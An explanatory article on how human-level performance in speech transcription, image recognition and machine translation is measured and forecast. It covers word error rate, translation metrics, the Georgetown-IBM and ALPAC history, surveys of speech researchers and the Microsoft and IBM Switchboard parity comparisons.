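# Forecasting human-level speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation, and what success at them shows about language understanding

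## What counts as human level in transcription, object recognition and translation

Speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation are among the oldest tasks in artificial intelligence. A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into written words, an object recogniser names what a picture shows, and a translation system converts text from one language into another. People do all three, some for a living, so researchers have always had a human standard to compare machines with, and they have been predicting since the 1950s when machines would reach it. Microsoft researchers published the three best-known claims that machines had done so: *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), on naming objects in photographs; *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), on telephone conversations; and *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic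 Chinese to English News Translation*, by Hassan and colleagues (2018).

A system reaches human parity when its score equals that of humans doing the same task under the same scoring. A claim of parity therefore depends on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, and on a human baseline, which is the human score researchers compare with the system's. Researchers have considerable freedom in choosing both.

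### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate. A scoring program lines the system's transcript up with a correct one, in the way that leaves the fewest differences, and counts the words that the system replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). It divides the total by N, the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

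If someone says "send the report to both of them" and the system writes "send a report to both them", it has made one substitution ("a" for "the") and one deletion ("of") in seven words, a word error rate of 28.6 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because inserted words count as errors but don't add to the number of words spoken, which is the denominator. If someone says "yes" and the system writes "yes it is", the rate is 200 percent.

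Word error rate counts every word equally. Both mistakes in the example are harmless, since a reader would still do the right thing. If the system had written "send the report to none of them", its error rate would have halved to 14.3 percent, but the meaning would have been reversed. Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?*, points out that a system with 1 percent error can fail its users if the task depends on exactly those words, while one with 15 percent may serve them perfectly well. The rate also depends on scoring conventions. A strict program will count "Apt." for "Apartment" as an error. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, removed punctuation before scoring and ignored laughter, breathing and words broken off halfway. The rate also varies by speaker. A tutorial at the artificial intelligence conference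 IJCAI (2015) noted that it is lower for native speakers and for men.

"The words actually spoken" are also harder to establish in conversation. When somebody reads a newspaper article aloud, the article shows what they said, but conversation has no such record. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) says that the only ground truth is what human transcribers wrote down. The reference transcript and the human baseline then both come from people listening to the same recording, and a machine that recognizes a mumbled word correctly is marked wrong if the reference transcript has it wrong.

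### Top-1 and top-5 error

Object recognition is simpler to score. The leading benchmark was the annual ImageNet challenge, in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the system's best guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which its five best guesses are all wrong.

The extra guesses are needed because the organisers had more than a million images and could afford to label only one object in each. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A system cannot know which fruit was labelled. If it answers "apple" first and "strawberry" second, it is wrong by top-1 and right by top-5. Both measures ranked the competitors in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5.

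ImageNet uses many categories that most people don't, including about 120 kinds of dog. Someone who sees at once that a picture shows a dog may not know that it shows a komondor. A person's score on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how well they have learned the categories.

### Scoring translations

A recording has more or less one correct transcript, but a sentence can have many correct translations. Evaluators compare machine output with a reference translation by a human professional. For the French sentence "Il est tombé malade hier", the reference might be "He fell ill yesterday". "Yesterday he got sick" is also correct, but it shares only two of its four words with the reference and no pair of neighbouring words, whereas the incorrect "He fell ill today" shares three words and two pairs.

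Overlap measures such as BLEU and chrF score a translation by counting how many short runs of words or characters it shares with a human reference translation. They worked tolerably while machine output was plainly worse than human work, because bad translations overlap less over a whole test set. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Last Translation Benchmark* that these measures become misleading as the gap closes. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined human references from the 2022 to 2024 rounds of WMT, the field's annual evaluation campaign. Annotators had marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the segments, depending on the language pair. A system that avoids such an error matches the reference less closely and scores lower for it.

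Developers have also trained neural networks to predict the rating a human would give. The networks' predictions correlate better with human judgement, but developers can game them, knowingly or not. In the 2025 WMT campaign, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human evaluators placed it considerably below the top systems (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Automatic metrics are therefore a poor substitute for human evaluation when testing a claim of parity.

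The simplest way for people to evaluate a translation is direct rating, in which a judge sees the source and the translation and gives a single score, commonly from 0 to 100. Error annotation is more detailed. Under the MQM protocol, expert annotators mark each faulty stretch of text, rate its severity and assign it to a category such as mistranslation or omission, which takes time and training. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced ESA, a lighter protocol in which annotators mark errors and their severity but not their categories, then give an overall score. In the paper's trial, ESA was 32 percent faster than MQM.

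Even careful ratings are noisy. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored the same English-to-Japanese translations twice, and two annotators using standard ESA differed by 15.9 points on average. Clearer instructions and a fixed meaning for each band of the scale (85 and above for complete transfer of meaning in natural language, 20 and below for text that needs retranslating from scratch) reduced the difference only to 13.4 points. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and Neubig, 2020) showed that the apparent quality of a translation also depends on who rates it, whether raters see the surrounding text, and how the reference translations were produced.

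### Which humans, and how carefully they worked

"Human level" can mean the score of an average person, of a professional on an ordinary working day, or of the best member of a careful panel. These scores differ, so a system can meet only some of these standards.

Human level in transcription depends on how the human baseline is measured. Telephone speech is the clearest example, because two teams measured human transcribers on the same recordings, a set of conversations between strangers from the Switchboard collection. Xiong and colleagues, at Microsoft, wanted to measure ordinary professional work. Microsoft already sent audio every week to a commercial transcription vendor, where one person typed and a second corrected, and one week the researchers included the test recordings without comment. The professionals' word error rate was 5.9 percent. Saon and colleagues, at IBM, commissioned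 three transcribers chosen for the quality of their past work. The transcribers listened to the audio three or four times, and a senior colleague then checked each transcript. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1 percent. A system with an error rate of 5.5 percent would therefore be better than human by Microsoft's baseline and worse than human by IBM's. The gap can be wider for other recordings. For another set of telephone conversations, Xiong and colleagues cite earlier human error rates of 4.1 to 4.5 percent for extremely careful transcription and 9.6 percent for quick transcription.

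The right baseline depends on the question. A firm deciding whether to drop its transcription vendor should use the 5.9 figure, but 5.1 or something lower is a better test of whether machines can transcribe speech more accurately than people who are trying hard.

The average person was hardly a practical benchmark for ImageNet, because many of its categories are dog breeds that most people can't tell apart. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* used a human error rate from a single annotator, who was closer to a specialist than to an average person. The annotator had trained on sample images beforehand, worked with thirteen example pictures beside every category name, and labelled 1,500 test images.

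Human accuracy depends as much on the test conditions as on the people tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people recruited online 960 questions about images, each with two possible answers. Participants got 66.9 percent right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look. The researchers gave the same questions to 20 AI models, some of them several years old. Thirteen models beat the human score for brief viewing, and six beat the score for unlimited viewing. On one set of questions, about small details in large images, the published human accuracy was close to 99 percent, but the highest human accuracy Kang and colleagues measured was 60.6 percent, perhaps because participants couldn't zoom in.

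Readers of benchmark reports can seldom tell what kind of people set the human score. Of 101 reports on image-question benchmarks that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it. Only one stated a time limit. Some fields have begun to ask for more detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and any difference between their test and the model's.

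### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast of "human-level" performance is as ambiguous as the phrase itself. Checking a forecast requires an event, a date or a probability (preferably both), and a resolution criterion, which is the rule that decides whether the event has happened. "Machines will soon transcribe as well as people" gives only a vague event. "There is a 70 percent chance that by the end of 2030 a system will transcribe these recordings with a word error rate no higher than that of two paid professionals working on the same audio" includes an event, a date, a probability and a resolution criterion. Without the comparison to professionals, two forecasters could look at the same 5.5 percent error rate and each claim to have been right. One outcome cannot refute a 70 percent forecast, but the outcomes of many such forecasts can show that the probabilities were wrong, if the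 events happen much more or less often than seven times in ten.

Hassan and colleagues give a good example of a resolution criterion, although they wrote it for a test rather than a forecast. They first define parity intuitively, saying that a machine has reached it if a bilingual judge finds its translation equivalent in quality to a human's. Because this definition doesn't specify how many judges or sentences to use, they adopt a statistical one. Under it, a machine has reached parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the quality scores people give its translations of a test set and those they give human translations of the same set.

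Anyone with the scores can apply that rule, but a small test is more likely to miss a real difference. Suppose the human translations are 3 points better on a 100-point scale, and the scores of single sentences have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 sentences on each side, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/100), or about 3.5 points, so a 3-point gap will usually not be statistically significant and the machine will be judged at parity. With 2,000 sentences on each side, the standard error falls to 0.8 points and the test will almost always detect the same gap. A forecaster who adopts this criterion should also specify the size of the test.

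### Parity on a benchmark, parity in use, and understanding

A system that meets a sound criterion has achieved parity only on a benchmark or, in Beaver's phrase, "in the tested corpus". Parity in ordinary use would mean doing as well as people do wherever the work is needed, including with strong accents, cheap microphones, technical jargon and bad spelling. Beaver, who relied on automatic transcripts of video calls with colleagues around the world, found in 2022 that they ranged from very good to unusable depending on who was talking. The public still thinks of machine translation as unreliable, and *Last Translation Benchmark* suggests that this is because a single critical failure may be enough to destroy a user's trust, even if the average quality is high.

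The parity papers made more cautious claims in their text than in their titles. Hassan and colleagues wrote that parity on one test set does not automatically carry over to other subjects or languages, and *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* states plainly that its result does not mean machine vision is better than human vision in general.

General language understanding is different from human-level performance on any of these tasks. Here, understanding language means grasping what is meant well enough to use it correctly in new situations; whether it requires anything more is disputed. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe an early goal of the field as "Understanding spoken language, or at least transcribing the words into writing". Transcription is a much weaker goal than understanding. Their first example of a machine that recognised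 speech, a celluloid toy dog of the 1920s called Radio Rex, responded to its name without understanding anything. Sound energy at around 500 hertz, which the vowel in "Rex" supplies, released a spring that made the dog move.

Translation seems to require more understanding than transcription or object recognition. One item in *Last Translation Benchmark* is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", to be translated into Czech. The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, so a translator has to infer from the record that these nurses are men and use the masculine. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine. These errors don't establish that the systems understand nothing, because contributors submitted sentences that leading systems had got wrong, and human translators make mistakes too. A correct translation by a later system would be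 just as hard to interpret, because the system might have inferred the nurses' sex from the record or been trained on this sentence, which is now public.

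## Early forecasts and the speech researchers' surveys, 1954 to 2021

The earliest well-known forecast to give a date for any of the three tasks was about translation. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University used an IBM 701 computer in New York to translate more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation "may well be an accomplished fact" in important fields and in several languages. IBM's press release for the event, *701 Translator* (1954), also includes his warning that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out.

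### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration and the ALPAC report

The program had a glossary of 250 Russian words and six rules. The linguists attached code numbers to the words, and the codes triggered the rules. For example, "gyeneral mayor" has to become "major general", so they gave "gyeneral" the code 21 and "mayor" the code 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it searched backwards for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. Word endings settled some ambiguities. The Russian root "ugl" can mean coal or angle, and the program chose "coal" for "uglya" and "angle" for "ugla", according to press accounts quoted in Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

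Dostert's optimism depended on extrapolating from this small system. He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is about seventeen times as many rules as the demonstration used for eighty times the vocabulary. Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a purpose-built translating machine within three to five years, by which time the Georgetown scholars thought they could finish the linguistic work. The *Christian Science Monitor*, which Hutchins quotes, reported that IBM and Georgetown expected a number of "brains" to be translating all languages within a few years. A week later, its editors pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words.

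The five years in Dostert's forecast ended in January 1959. By 1963 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research on machine translation for about a decade, and they wanted independent advice. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964.

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) provided the kind of criterion that Dostert's forecast lacked. The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text in another language by algorithm, without human translation or editing. By that definition, it concluded, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect". Georgetown's project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but people had to correct it. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary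 human ones and cost more.

ALPAC printed samples from four systems that had recently translated an article on space biology. One system left the reader to choose between "sun/sunny/solar", another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and the US Air Force's system rendered cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". The 1954 sentences were more readable than these samples because they were short and the Georgetown linguists had selected them. ALPAC also cited a test in which people reading raw machine translations of physics texts were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

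Dostert's forecast had therefore failed for general scientific text. He could have replied that the Air Force was already issuing machine translations after human editing, and that he had promised only "important functional areas". He had never specified how good the translations would be or how much human help the machine could have.

ALPAC gave no date in its own forecast. The committee thought machine translation very unlikely to arrive quickly, but said no one could guarantee that it would not. Victor Yngve of MIT told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would acquire the necessary knowledge. He had written elsewhere that a machine would first have to understand what it was translating, an objection Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had raised before him.

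The committee also doubted that anyone needed the technology. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. According to Hutchins (1996), the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. ALPAC's pessimism is therefore hard to score as a forecast, because the report helped cause the slow progress that the committee predicted.

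### The Summer Vision Project

In July 1966, four months before ALPAC's report came out, the mathematician Seymour Papert wrote *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a plan for a group of summer workers at MIT. He hoped to build "a significant part of a visual system", and he divided the work among about a dozen people. An undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, coordinated the meetings. Computer scientists often exaggerate the plan when they retell it, saying that it aimed to solve computer vision in one summer and put an undergraduate in charge.

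Papert's first goal was a program that could divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The program would then describe each region's shape and surface, and finally name the objects by matching them with a stored vocabulary. For July, he proposed scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders in uniform colours against a plain background. In August, the group would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

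These work targets were ambitious, though none was a forecast of human-level vision. Naming a cup in an ordinary picture requires a program to cope with changes of shape, lighting and viewpoint, and Papert allowed weeks for it. *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), which covers some work up to February 1970, still described computer vision as a major line of research. The general problem of naming objects clearly remained unsolved after the summer, though that doesn't prove that the group missed its August targets.

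### Kurzweil's translating telephones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made some of the best-known later forecasts about speech and translation in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He expected that telephones would translate between speakers of different languages in the 2000s and that people would create most text by dictation by 2009.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct or "essentially correct", a category for predictions he thought were only a few years from coming true. He conceded that no translating telephone was on sale as of June 2009. By December, he wrote, translation apps were among the most popular applications for several kinds of phone, citing Jibbigo, a Spanish-English voice translator for the iPhone.

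Whether this proves Kurzweil right depends on what a translating telephone has to do. If he predicted only that the technology would exist, an app that gets simple travel phrases across is enough. Two strangers discussing a contract would need something much better. Kurzweil seems to have had a fairly low standard in mind. In a piece written as an imaginary look back from the future, he described the first translating telephones as usable but "far from perfect" and said that the service was not routinely offered. By that standard his date was about right. Speech researchers held the same device to a higher standard, as their own forecasts show.

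### Five surveys of speech researchers

Dostert and Kurzweil gave individual forecasts, but surveys have also recorded what a large group of speech recognition specialists expected. In 1997 Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield surveyed attendees of ASRU, a leading workshop on automatic speech recognition and understanding. The workshop has repeated the survey every six years since. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) combines the results of all five rounds, which span 24 years.

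The survey is a list of statements that might come true. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, gives the original instruction: "Insert the year in which you estimate the statement will become true". People could write an X for "never", or a past year if they thought the statement was already true. The first survey had twelve statements, including one about dictation software on new computers and another that read "No more need for speech research". The organisers kept these twelve in every round and had added eighteen more by 2015. Because the wording stayed the same, changes in the answers reflect changes in opinion or in who replied.

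The usual summary is the median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted by date. "Never" counts as later than any year, so if more than half the respondents choose it, the median is "never". That happened with "No more need for speech research" in each of the first four surveys. The median is much less sensitive than the mean to extreme answers. In 1997 one respondent gave the year 3001 for machines matching the average human transcriber. That answer raised the mean of the dated answers from about 2033 to 2046, while the median was 2020.

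Three of the statements concern human-level transcription or spoken translation. The first is "Speech recognition accuracy equals that of the average (individual) human transcriber". The second describes telephones that let people on opposite sides of the world talk without a common language, and the third describes a system that translates speech as well as a human interpreter. The table gives the median year for each, with the share of "never" answers in brackets.

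| Survey | Respondents | Equals average transcriber | Translating telephones | Equals human interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 (9%) | – | – |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 (19%) | 2030 (6%) | – |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 (19%) | 2040 (11%) | – |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 (4%) | 2035 (0%) | 2050 (15%) |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 (0%) | 2034 (0%) | 2036 (0%) |

Kurzweil had expected translating telephones in the 2000s. In 2009, the year he thought they had arrived, the median speech researcher expected them in 2040, and one in nine thought they would never come. Even in 2021 the median forecast was 2034. The researchers knew about the phone apps, so they must mostly have been imagining something better. Kurzweil's forecast that people would create most text by speech did worse. In 2009 more than half the respondents said this would never happen, and in 2021 the median forecast was 2050.

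### The receding horizon

Between 1997 and 2009, the median forecast for parity in transcription moved from 2020 to 2035, so parity went from 23 years away to 26. Had the forecast been stable, parity would have been 11 years away in 2009. By 2021 the median had moved earlier, to 2030, which was nine years away.

The first twelve statements show a similar pattern overall. Their median forecast was 13 years ahead in 1997, 17 in 2003, 19 in 2009, 10 in 2015 and 9 in 2021. Moore and Marxer describe the latest results as a dramatic increase in optimism. The drop in "never" answers, from 17 percent in 2015 to 2 percent in 2021, supports that description, but the median hardly does, since it fell by only one year over the same period.

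Habit is one explanation for the receding dates. Moore found that the most common answers in both the 1997 and 2003 surveys were about ten years away, and concluded that people tend to predict that hard problems will be solved a fixed number of years in the future. One participant in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this had been true 25 years earlier and would remain true for another 25.

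The researchers may also have put parity far off because they expected to keep the same methods indefinitely and saw them improving slowly. Most speech recognisers in 2003 used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities, and n-grams, which predict each word from the few before it. In that year's survey, 41 percent of respondents said that most systems would never abandon hidden Markov models, and 47 percent said the same of n-grams. By 2021, after deep learning had changed the methods, no respondents said this of either. Moore and Marxer's *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (2016), an earlier paper on the first four surveys, suggests that deep learning and the launch of Apple's assistant Siri in 2011 explain the recovery in confidence.

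Some forecasts moved later for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. The median year by which respondents expected booking airline tickets by voice over the telephone to be the norm moved from 2007 in the first survey to 2032 in the fourth, when 41 percent answered "never". Respondents explained that people preferred to book on the web. A technology can be good enough and still go unused, so forecasts of adoption are poor evidence about when machines will match people. The statement about transcribers is better evidence because it concerns only accuracy.

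### Round years and withheld results

All five medians for transcription parity are multiples of five. People who are unsure of a date tend to choose a round one, and in each of the first four surveys the answers had a peak at 2050. The median for a machine that could hold a ten-minute telephone conversation without the caller noticing was 2050 in 1997, 2003 and 2009. This could reflect a stable forecast, with the event twelve years closer by the last of these surveys. It is at least as likely that respondents kept picking the middle of the century to mean "a long way off".

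In the 2021 survey, the median forecast was 2030 for five of the original twelve statements, including those on telephone conversation, automatic transcripts of courts and parliaments, and voice control in cars. These achievements are so different that it would be a coincidence if they all arrived in the same year. The change in the transcription median from 2035 to 2030 could be a single step on a coarse scale, so "nine years away" is only a rough estimate.

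The 1997 results were more negative than the organisers had expected, and after discussing how funding agencies might react, the workshop participants agreed not to publish them. Their worry was understandable after what had happened to machine translation following ALPAC. But until Moore published the results in 2005, together with those from 2003, outsiders could not compare the field's public promises with its members' anonymous answers. Respondents in later rounds may have answered differently because they knew funders might read the results.

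### What 21 answers can show

Although the online workshop had many attendees, only 21 people replied in 2021, so each reply accounts for almost 5 percentage points. If 4 percent of the field still believed, as in 2015, that machines would never match the average transcriber, a random sample of 21 would include nobody of that opinion about 42 percent of the time. The fall from 4 percent to zero is therefore no evidence of a change of mind. The fall from 19 percent in 2009 is harder to explain by chance, because a random sample of 21 would miss a group that large only about 1.2 percent of the time.

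However, the sample was not random, because people chose whether to reply. Of the respondents, 62 percent gave their names, compared with 11 percent in 2015. Moore and Marxer take this as a sign that people answered carefully, but it could equally mean that the survey mostly attracted people who were confident about the field and willing to say so. The same people did not answer each time, so the surveys can't show whether any individual became more optimistic.

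The change is largest for matching human interpreters. The median forecast was 2050 in the 2015 survey, 35 years away, and 2036 in the 2021 survey, 15 years away. The size of the change is very uncertain because the comparison rests on two surveys, the second with only 21 respondents, but its direction fits the fall in "never" answers across the survey. In 2015 respondents expected translating telephones fifteen years before interpreter-level translation, but by 2021 the gap was two years. Perhaps respondents had come to expect a translating telephone to be nearly as good as an interpreter, or perhaps they expected rapid progress once the first good systems appeared.

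Microsoft claimed human parity in transcribing telephone conversations in 2016. In the 2021 survey, at least half of the respondents still dated parity in transcription to 2030 or later, even though they could give a year in the past. The survey's statement about the average transcriber doesn't specify any recordings, so these respondents could have accepted Microsoft's measurements on one benchmark without believing that machines had reached parity in ordinary use.

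The 1997 forecast has no single score, for the same reason. Its median of 2020 was four years too late if Microsoft's result counts as success, and at least ten years too early if the 2021 respondents were right.

### Hannun's predictions for 2030

The speech researcher Awni Hannun published forecasts in August 2021 in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*. Hannun (2021) accepted that machines had beaten professional transcribers on the two most studied benchmarks several years earlier, but wrote that people still understood speech better in most settings. He concluded that word error rate on those benchmarks was no longer a good guide to practical value. He predicted that by 2030, and possibly much sooner, researchers would stop publishing papers whose only result was a lower error rate from a new model design.

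His other predictions were about how people would build and use speech recognisers:

- Developers would routinely start from pretrained models, and in particular from self-supervised ones, which learn from recordings that nobody has transcribed.
- Most recognition would run on the user's own device, for privacy, speed and reliability without an internet connection.
- Recognisers would adapt to individual users. In one experiment that Hannun cites, giving a model the user's contact list raised the share of names it recognised from 2.4 to 73.5 percent.
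- Recognisers would pass other programs a set of possible transcripts with different weights, instead of a single best guess.
- Software would do 99 percent of transcription work, while people checked quality and dealt with difficult passages.
- Voice assistants would improve "incrementally, not fundamentally".

In late 2026, four years remain, and some of his predictions are hard to judge because Hannun gave no way of measuring them. His figure of 99 percent for transcription work could refer to hours of audio, paid jobs or money spent. If it refers to hours, automatic captions on video sites and in meeting software strongly support his prediction. Paid transcription was also becoming more automated soon after he wrote. In The Gradient's *The Future of Speech Recognition* (2022), Miguel Jetté and Corey Miller of the transcription company Rev wrote that its human transcribers edited machine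 drafts. That matches the division of labour Hannun expected, although Rev sells this service and so has an interest in saying that it works.

Hannun was right about pretrained models, but only partly right about how developers would train them. Whisper, a widely used recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, is a pretrained model that many developers build on. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the web, whereas Hannun had expected models to learn mostly from recordings without transcripts. Word error rate is also still used to rank systems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used it in 2025 to rank the recognisers on its public leaderboard. This doesn't refute Hannun, because he was predicting the end of a kind of research paper, and engineers may keep using a measure after it stops interesting researchers.

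Hannun's forecast about voice assistants proved too pessimistic in a little over two years. He argued that recognition was no longer what held assistants back. He thought the obstacles were keeping up a conversation, using its context and answering questions on a wide range of subjects, and he did not expect anyone to solve these problems by 2030. OpenAI released ChatGPT fifteen months after his paper and added spoken conversation to it in September 2023. General-purpose language models still make mistakes, but they can follow a long conversation and discuss almost any subject, which is far more than an incremental improvement on the assistants of 2021. Hannun had warned in the same paper that people who extrapolate from current progress tend to be too optimistic about the near future and too pessimistic about the distant one.

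## Speech recognition: the 2016 parity claim and later tests

In October 2016, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft claimed parity in transcription, reporting that their system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on 3.7 hours of telephone calls. In the survey five years later, the median speech researcher forecast parity for 2030.

### The telephone recordings

The calls come from two collections. In Switchboard, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic, such as sport or politics. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The test set, from the US standards agency NIST, dates from 2000 and has 40 sides of conversations from each collection, with about 21,400 words from Switchboard and 21,600 from CallHome. CallHome is much harder to transcribe because people who know each other speak more casually and leave more unsaid, and sometimes two of them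 share one end of the line.

Switchboard also provides a record of progress, because researchers had tested recognisers on it for more than twenty years. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives word error rates of 43 percent for a good recogniser in 1995, 19.3 percent for Cambridge University's in 2000, and 8.0 percent for IBM's in 2015. The usual estimate for people was 4 percent. When Xiong and colleagues looked for its source, they found only a "personal communication", so they measured the human error rate themselves.

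### Microsoft's result

In Microsoft's system, several neural networks, trained on about 2,000 hours of telephone speech, estimated which speech sounds were present in each short slice of audio. A simple language model, which predicts each word from the three before it, helped turn those estimates into a list of up to 500 likely transcripts for each utterance. Neural language models then rescored these transcripts, which cut the error rate on Switchboard from 8.6 to 6.6 percent for one of the sound-recognising networks. A last step combined the output of the different networks word by word. The full combination had an error rate of 5.8 percent on Switchboard and 11.0 percent on CallHome.

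The professional transcribers had error rates of 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome. The system therefore made about 21 fewer word errors than they did on Switchboard and 65 fewer on CallHome. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), who had both worked on the system, found in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that neither difference was statistically significant. The result supports the claim that the machine did as well as the transcribers, but not that it did better.

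The transcribers worked as they ordinarily did and heard the same clips as the machine, each a sentence or fragment from one side of the call. The words were easier to hear because the other speaker never talked over them, but the transcribers lacked the context of the conversation. Someone who has followed a family call for five minutes can often work out a mumbled word that they couldn't identify from a four-second clip.

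The scoring favoured the humans in one respect. Stolcke and Droppo say the team adjusted the human transcripts to fit the scoring conventions, partly by trial and error on the test itself. They admit this was a kind of cheating on the transcribers' behalf.

### IBM's re-measurement

Saon and colleagues at IBM thought 5.9 percent was rather high, given the old estimate of 4 percent, and commissioned the more careful transcription described earlier. The first pass alone took each transcriber 12 to 14 times the length of the audio, or roughly 44 to 52 hours. The table gives word error rates in percent. IBM's transcribers were scored after a senior colleague checked their work.

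| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professional transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's transcriber 1 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Microsoft's 2016 system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's 2017 system | 5.5 | 10.3 |

On Switchboard, Microsoft's 2016 system reached the level of ordinary professional work but did worse than all three of IBM's transcribers. IBM's system did better than one of them and worse than the other two. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, August 2017) reported an error rate of 5.1 percent, equal to the best of the three. Using the best transcriber as the baseline instead of ordinary professional work therefore moves the date of parity on Switchboard by only ten months.

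On CallHome, Microsoft's 2016 system matched Microsoft's transcribers but made 62 percent more errors than IBM's best transcriber. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". IBM's choice of its best transcriber explains little of the difference between the two comparisons, because even the worst of the three had an error rate of only 8.7 percent before the senior colleague checked the transcripts.

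Context is a more likely explanation. Stolcke and Droppo learned from the IBM team that its transcribers could listen to the whole conversation. These transcribers also left out far fewer words. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted them 20 and 18 times. Xiong and colleagues suggest that professionals may skip words they are unsure of or be under pressure to work fast.

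Microsoft's comparison gave the people and the machine the same input, which is an advantage. But a transcriber normally gets the whole call, so the comparison is weaker evidence of which would do the job better. The inputs also no longer matched for Microsoft's improved 2017 system, which used the earlier part of a conversation to predict what would come next. IBM's baseline is better for systems of that kind.

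IBM's researchers gave two reasons why machines did so much worse on CallHome. By an apparent oversight, 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appeared in the training data, so a system could have learned their voices. The training data also included 1,960 hours of calls between strangers but only 15 hours of CallHome recordings.

Stolcke and Droppo checked whether their system had benefited from training on some of the test speakers. Its error rate was 5.9 percent on those speakers and 7.5 percent on the four who were not in the training data. However, the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these voices, had error rates of 6.0 and 7.7 percent on the same two groups, so the four new speakers were apparently harder to understand. Four people are a small sample, but the result makes the lack of family calls in the training data the more plausible reason.

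By 2021, speech recognition systems had little room left to improve on Switchboard. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported error rates of 5.0 percent on Switchboard and 10.0 percent on CallHome with only 300 hours of training speech. They set a further record with 2,000 hours and wrote that they were practically at the benchmark's limit. There is a limit because people disagree about what some speakers said. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites earlier work in which 95 percent of the differences between very careful transcribers were judgement calls over contractions, hesitations and rapid or difficult speech. On CallHome, however, 10.0 percent is still well above the 6.8 percent error rate of IBM's best transcriber.

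### How human and machine errors compared

Two transcripts can have the same error rate but very different mistakes. Stolcke and Droppo compared the machine's mistakes with people's in Microsoft's 2016 experiment and found them surprisingly similar. Speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe tended to be hard for people too, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Machine and people both made most of their errors on short words, such as "was" for "is" or "a" for "the".

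The one large exception was that the machine confused hesitations such as "uh" with acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". It wrote an acknowledgement in place of a hesitation 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while the transcribers did so 4 and 5 times. A person who says "uh" usually wants to keep talking, while "uh-huh" invites the other person to continue.

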